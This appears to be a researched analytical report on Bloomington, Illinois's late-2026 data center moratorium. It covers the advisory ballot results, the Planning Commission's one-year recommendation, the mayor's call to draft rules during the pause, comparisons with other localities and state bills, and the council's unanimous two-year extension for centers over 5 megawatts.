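Without a state law, staff would compare the site plan with the 2025 standards. The lot is about 808 feet on each side, so the required natural buffer would be about 81 feet wide, while the October 2026 draft calls for a distance of 1,000 feet from homes. The zoning code would not limit the center's water use or generator tests. If the plan met the written standards, the developer could insist on approval without a hearing or a council vote. Aurora approved data centers in much the same way when it treated them as warehouses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities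 Fight to Keep Up* (2026).

The council might still have time to act. Illinois courts have let cities withhold a permit when a conflicting ordinance is already pending. But an owner who has spent substantial money in good faith, expecting a permit, can acquire a right to build under the old rules, as the Illinois Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Skokie Town House Builders v. Village of Morton Grove* (1959). A developer who bought the land during a well-publicized pause would have trouble proving they spent the money in good faith, expecting a permit, but one who waited until the pause expired and then spent heavily while the council did nothing would have a better case.

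State legislation would change the same application in different ways:

| State law in force | Effect on the application |
|---|---|
| House Bill 5755 | A hearing, 60 days for a petition and possibly a binding referendum |
| Senate Bill 4206 | A hearing, and Normal's written consent if the site is within 3 miles of it |
| POWER Act | The developer pays for its energy, reports water use and signs a community benefit agreement |
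| Senate proposal of 1 December | A community benefit agreement and annual payments |
| Statewide moratorium | No new center while the moratorium lasts |

Under House Bill 5755, opponents who filed their petition in February 2029 would probably be too late for the April ballot. The vote would then take place in March 2030, giving the city more than a year to write the rules it had failed to finish. If nobody filed a petition, the 2025 standards would apply to the developer again after one hearing and a 60-day wait.

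The POWER Act would do more about electricity bills but might not require data centers to be farther from homes. Its supporters' descriptions include noise limits but no minimum distance, so the 81-foot buffer could remain even if the bill passed. Senate Bill 4206 would let Bloomington set a distance, but the council would still have to pass an ordinance.

Failing to adopt rules can also help a project that residents oppose. Illinois Times reported that in June, one Illinois county board voted 6 to 5 against a data center ordinance while the company Hut 8 had a proposal in the county. The ordinance would have helped officials get developers to commit to safeguards.

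## November 2026: the one-year recommendation and the mayor's response

On 9 November 2026, a week before the Planning Commission's second hearing, a resident urged the City Council to ban hyperscale data centers and cited recent election results as a mandate (Seils, 2026, *Bloomington council hears call for hyperscale data center ban*). The resident almost certainly meant an advisory question on the 3 November ballot. Among Bloomington voters who answered it, 77.5 percent wanted the city to have a moratorium on hyperscale data centers, according to WGLT figures quoted in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026).

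### What the voters were asked

On 1 June, six days after the council adopted the pause, registered voters of the City of Bloomington Township met at the Bloomington Center for the Performing Arts and voted to put the question on the ballot. The township is a local government that operates alongside the city. WGLT reported that more than 100 people attended, all in favor of a moratorium, while WMBD reported more than 200. The votes on the two other questions that night were 94 to 15 and 107 to 4, so about 110 people voted on each.

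Local news outlets described the question differently. WMBD called it a recommendation to extend the six-month pause. The WGLT report that Miller quotes describes it as a question about making the moratorium permanent, but gives the result as support for Bloomington to "implement" one, which the city had already done. The difference affects the resident's argument because a permanent moratorium would be a ban, while a voter who only wanted a longer pause could have answered yes and still expected the city to allow a data center later, under better rules.

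The question was advisory. *Voters signal rejection of data centers, grocery tax and pro-Israel laws* (Marello and Warnecke, 2026) describes such questions as not actionable but able to signal what voters think. The result did not require the council to act, and it could not make a ban lawful if Illinois law does not allow one.

The ballot was still much better evidence of public opinion than the hearings. At the three spring sessions that WGLT counted, 47 of 50 speakers opposed data centers. The ballot also reached people who would never attend a public meeting, and more than one in five voters opposed even a pause. Opposition in Bloomington was broad, but less uniform than it appeared at the hearings.

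Other Illinois communities asked their voters more directly. In Joliet, nearly 80 percent said the city council should not approve data centers for artificial intelligence. Four townships in Madison County asked whether residents supported data center development. In Chouteau Township, 83.27 percent said no, as did at least 74 percent in each of the others, according to the reports Miller collected. Bloomington's 77.5 percent falls within that range, so its voters would probably have rejected hyperscale centers too. That is a guess, because the ballot did not ask about them. The Joliet and Madison County votes were also advisory.

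The national results were even more one-sided. By 13 November, voters across the country had decided 47 local measures on data centers in 2026, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Measures are more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project, so these places are not a random sample. An exit poll described in CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* avoids that problem. It found that big majorities of midterm voters, including most Republicans, opposed a data center in their own community.

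The same poll helps explain why better rules might not win over Bloomington's opponents. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters opposed having a data center nearby. A resident with that view has little reason to care whether the chillers are 1,000 or 1,500 feet from the nearest house. Zach Gittrich had raised a similar concern at the May forum when he asked what a data center's AI would be used for. The city's drafts covered water, noise and penalties, but not how the AI would be used.

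### The hearing of 16 November

The commission met on Monday evening, again at the Bloomington Center for the Performing Arts. The crowd was smaller than in October, when Denison counted at least 42 commenters, but speakers made much the same points. Seils reported that they generally opposed the draft regulations and preferred an outright ban on hyperscale projects.

The smaller crowd in November is weak evidence of fading interest. The October hearing drew more people even though it started at 4 p.m. on a Friday, which should have been harder for people with jobs. But residents had only six days to read the second draft before the November hearing, and by then the moratorium was likely to continue for some time anyway. Opponents could also cite the ballot result, which was stronger evidence for their position than another 42 speeches would have been.

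The speakers opposed the draft, so they were relying on the pause to keep the weaker 2025 standards from applying again. The city council of St. Cloud, Minnesota, took a bigger risk in the same season, because the city had no rules that would stop a large data center. The planning commission had approved strict rules, but the council rejected them 4–3 after more than two dozen residents spoke against allowing data centers, and asked for a one-year moratorium instead, according to WJON's *St. Cloud Council Votes 4-3 Against Data Center Rules, Eyes One-year Moratorium*. Mayor Jake Anderson warned that if the moratorium failed, the city would have no safeguards and would have to start again at the planning commission.

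Bloomington's commission could avoid that risk because the moratorium was still in force. The proposal up for a vote was a six-month extension, but the commission recommended a one-year extension.

A six-month extension would have ended at an awkward time. If the original pause ended on 26 November, six months after its adoption, the extension would have run out on 26 May 2027. The legislature's spring session normally ends on 31 May, and in 2026 lawmakers were still arguing about data center incentives in its last days. The city would have had to finish its rules, or extend the pause again, just before it learned what the state had done. Bloomington also elects part of its council in April 2027, so new members would have had only a few weeks to study the draft rules.

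| Extension | Pause ends | Total length of pause | State legislative sessions before it ends |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Six months, as proposed | Late May 2027 | 12 months | Nearly all of spring 2027 |
| One year, as the commission recommended | Late November 2027 | 18 months | Spring 2027 and most or all of the autumn veto session |
| Two years, as the council decided | Late November 2028 | 30 months | The above, spring 2028 and most or all of that autumn's veto session |

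A one-year extension would cover one full round of state lawmaking and give the city about six months after the spring session to respond. Recommending it also let the commission avoid choosing between the draft rules and a ban. Residents who wanted a ban would get the same practical result for another 12 months, while the city could keep working on rules that many of them disliked.

The recommendation left the draft ordinance unfinished, and the mayor was still talking about drafting an ordinance the day after the hearing. In the meantime, a 4-megawatt center, which was too small for the moratorium to cover, would not have had to meet any of the new rules on water or generator testing, even if the final ordinance would later apply them to centers its size.

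### The mayor's response

On 17 November, Brady said that the moratorium could not be idle time. He wanted to keep local control of data center regulations and have stakeholders use the pause to draft an ordinance so that the city would not be unprepared (Seils, 2026, *Bloomington mayor says data center moratorium cannot be idle time*).

The rumors in March had already caught the city off guard, and it took two months to adopt a pause. A real application would have been harder to handle, because the city would have had only the 2025 standards to rely on against a developer with a lawyer and a site plan.

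Brady's warning also had a practical basis, because a moratorium does not stop developers from preparing. In Indianapolis, the City-County Council voted 23 to 1 for a halt on new projects through the end of 2027. The one opponent, Michael-Paul Hart, said the city should set clear standards instead and developers would probably spend the pause drafting blueprints for the day it ended, according to WIBC's *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*. Bloomington's pause does not prevent that either, and if it ends before the city has new rules, it will mostly have helped the developer.

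Hart treated standards and a moratorium as alternatives. Brady wanted the standards written during the pause, which seems the better plan for a city that had already written two drafts. But it depends on someone doing the work, and "stakeholders" is vague about who that would be. It could mean the city staff who wrote the drafts, the Planning Commission, the utilities, or the residents who had just said they would rather have no such ordinance. Those residents may not want to help write rules for something they hope to prohibit.

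Other governments gave the job to a specific group. Champaign County created a data center task force in February 2026, two months before its board adopted a moratorium, and planned for the two to run at the same time, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County takes first step towards a one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Its members included Andrew Rehn of Prairie Rivers Network, who later sat on Bloomington's August panel, and Kevin Sage, president of a regional building trades council. The two publicly disagreed about how long the pause should last, but both were responsible for the standards that would follow it.

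Fort Worth, Texas, appointed Michael Slattery, director of an environmental studies institute at Texas Christian University, to lead a city commission. It worked for months, drew on about 1,500 surveys from residents and made 19 recommendations, CBS News reported. One was for a pilot study of low-frequency noise, which Bloomington's 2025 code limits but doesn't define. A commission like this takes some money and staff time, but it gives the council a list to accept or reject item by item, and the public knows who is responsible for producing it.

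Brady's position also rested on local control. The veto session was under way in Springfield that week, and supporters of the POWER Act were due to rally at the Capitol the next day. If the legislature passed statewide rules while Bloomington had only a draft ordinance, the city would have to adapt to the state's decisions. An adopted ordinance would not protect the city from a state law that expressly limited home rule, but officials could at least show lawmakers what such a law would displace.

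Brady had not been entirely consistent about the state's role, since in July he had looked to the state to settle whether a ban was legal. If he wanted the state to decide only that question and leave the rest to cities, he was asking for a much narrower bill than the POWER Act.

### Nine months or twelve

In April, Champaign County had debated how long its own moratorium should last, and most of the arguments apply to Bloomington. A committee cut the proposed length from one year to nine months. After dozens of residents asked for the longer period, the full board restored it. More than 100 people came to support the moratorium, according to NPR Illinois.

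Board member Emily Rodriguez, who proposed the longer term, said her biggest reason was that staff did not have the capacity to finish in nine months. That argument is less persuasive in Bloomington, where staff could evidently write rules quickly. The city published its first draft 44 days after the August forum and a revised one 32 days after that. Establishing the facts was slower, especially how much water the lakes can reliably provide. The city's consultant had said a new study would need a year of data, so six more months would not have been enough, and a one-year extension would have been enough only if the study began almost at once.

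Amy Young of Urbana thought a shorter pause could lead to lawsuits from developers, and called twelve months of due diligence "our legal insurance policy." Careful study does help a government defend its rules. If a developer challenges a required distance of 1,000 feet, a county that measured noise at several distances can defend the rule more easily than one that copied the number from a neighbor. But a longer pause adds this protection only if the government uses the time for study.

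A long pause also carries legal risk, because the Supreme Court suggested in the Lake Tahoe case that moratoriums longer than a year deserve skepticism. Champaign County's moratorium lasted twelve months, but Bloomington had already used six months before considering an extension. The six-month extension would have brought the total to exactly a year, while the commission's recommendation would have brought it to eighteen months. Eighteen months was probably still defensible, but Young's argument for taking a full year does not support taking a year and a half.

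Several Champaign County residents also wanted to give the state time to pass its own rules. Rehn said that knowing whether the legislation would pass would help the county decide what to do about its moratorium. But the POWER Act did not pass in either the spring or the veto session. Champaign County's twelve-month moratorium expires in April 2027, before the next spring session normally ends, so the county may still have to act before the state does.

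The state has missed two chances in one year to set its rules, so if Bloomington wants to see them before writing its own, it needs a long pause, perhaps longer than a year. For the same reason, the city might reasonably stop waiting for the state, at least on rules about distance and noise.

The building trades unions in Champaign County supported a moratorium but wanted the shorter one. Krissy Webber of the roofers' union said nine months would let the county develop clear policies and bring in expertise, and she doubted that more time would mean better policy. Aurora's experience supports her view. It adopted detailed rules on 24 March 2026, a day after its 180-day pause had been due to expire, according to The Voice's *Aurora approves new, first-of-its kind regulations on data center development*, though the city dates the rules to 25 March. Staff had used a one-time, 30-day extension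 in case the council needed longer, but the council needed only a day or two of it.

Reno, Nevada, made the opposite choice in June. During a nine-hour meeting, its council considered a six-month pause and voted 6 to 1 to lengthen it to 31 August 2027, or until rules were in place. Construction unions objected there too. Council member Devon Reese said the city needed more time because government is "very bad at moving quickly" and does poor work when it tries, according to KUNR's *Reno City Council extends data center moratorium into 2027* (2026). Aurora wrote stricter and more specific rules in six months than many places manage in a year, though Reese may be right about government in general. Bloomington's drafts, which borrowed from Aurora's rules, were well past the stage where haste was the main danger.

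Sage argued that the delay would hurt construction workers. Residents had complained that data centers create mostly temporary jobs, and he answered that every construction job is temporary. "I have never been on a permanent job," he said of his work as a pipefitter. When a pause drives a project to another state, people in his trade lose a year of work, which permanent staffing figures do not capture. Nobody can measure that loss in Bloomington, because no developer had made a public proposal and the pause stops developers from filing one.

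Rehn told the unions that the pause would end as soon as the county finished its ordinance, and that answer holds however fast staff work. It also applies in Bloomington, where the council can repeal its moratorium whenever its rules are ready. If a pause is too short and a developer acquires a right to build under the old rules, the damage can be harder to reverse than the harm from a pause that is too long.

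The weakness in Rehn's answer is that people work to deadlines. A council that knows it has another year may put off the hardest decisions, such as how high to set the fines. A long moratorium with an early deadline for the ordinance would address both concerns. The city would have extra time if the work ran late, and residents could hold it to the earlier deadline.

### Normal and Tazewell County

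Tazewell County, west of McLean County, planned something similar. Its proposed nine-month pause would run to 27 July 2027, according to Northern Public Radio. Board member Eric Stahl aimed to have an ordinance by February, five months before the pause would end. Jaclynn Workman, the county's community development administrator, said there was no set date but hoped for a vote by the time the pause ended.

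She had reason to be careful. In October, the only rule in Tazewell County's draft was that a data center had to be in an industrial zone. By then, Bloomington had published a draft with distances, studies and two kinds of agreement. If the length of a pause depended on how much work was left, Bloomington would have needed less additional time than the county.

Another reason Tazewell County chose nine months was the 3 November election, which would replace many board members, with the new ones taking office in December. The original idea was six months, and the land use committee added three because of this turnover. New members need time to learn what their predecessors heard, and may not agree with it. Bloomington's April election raises the same problem on a smaller scale, and a six-month extension would have left its new members even less time.

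Town staff in Normal had asked for a moratorium so they could study best practices, evaluate local conditions and develop standards, because the existing land-use rules were not designed for data centers, according to Stock. The town council extended the moratorium on 21 September (Fogerson, 2026, *Normal Town Council hears financial trends, approves data center moratorium extension*), ten weeks before it would have expired and less than four weeks after the joint forum with Bloomington.

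Normal could decide on its extension calmly because no data center operator had contacted the town when it proposed the pause, and extending early avoided a vote just before the pause expired. Bloomington planned to finish its rules first and did not take up an extension until November. The city produced two drafts in the autumn, so the tighter schedule may have helped. But by the second hearing, only ten days remained before the moratorium expired, and the city had to decide how long to extend it in the same weeks that residents were reading the draft rules.

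The two pauses also differ in scope. Normal's had no size threshold when the town adopted it, so its reach depends heavily on what counts as a data center. Jacksonville, another Illinois city, faced this problem while considering a one-year pause around the start of December. Alderman Rob Thomas said a version proposed by residents was so broad that ordinary businesses, and even the radio station interviewing him, could not have had server rooms, according to WLDS's *Jacksonville Alderman discusses Data Center Moratorium Ordinance proposal*. A limit of 5 megawatts avoids most of this trouble and makes a long pause easier to accept, because the pause doesn't affect local businesses with a room full of servers.

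### The council's decision

The City Council voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by two years for proposals that would use more than 5 megawatts, Seils reported early on Tuesday, 24 November. The vote so almost certainly took place at the council's regular meeting on Monday, 23 November, three days before the original six months ran out. The commission had recommended a shorter extension, and the one on its agenda a week earlier was for six months.
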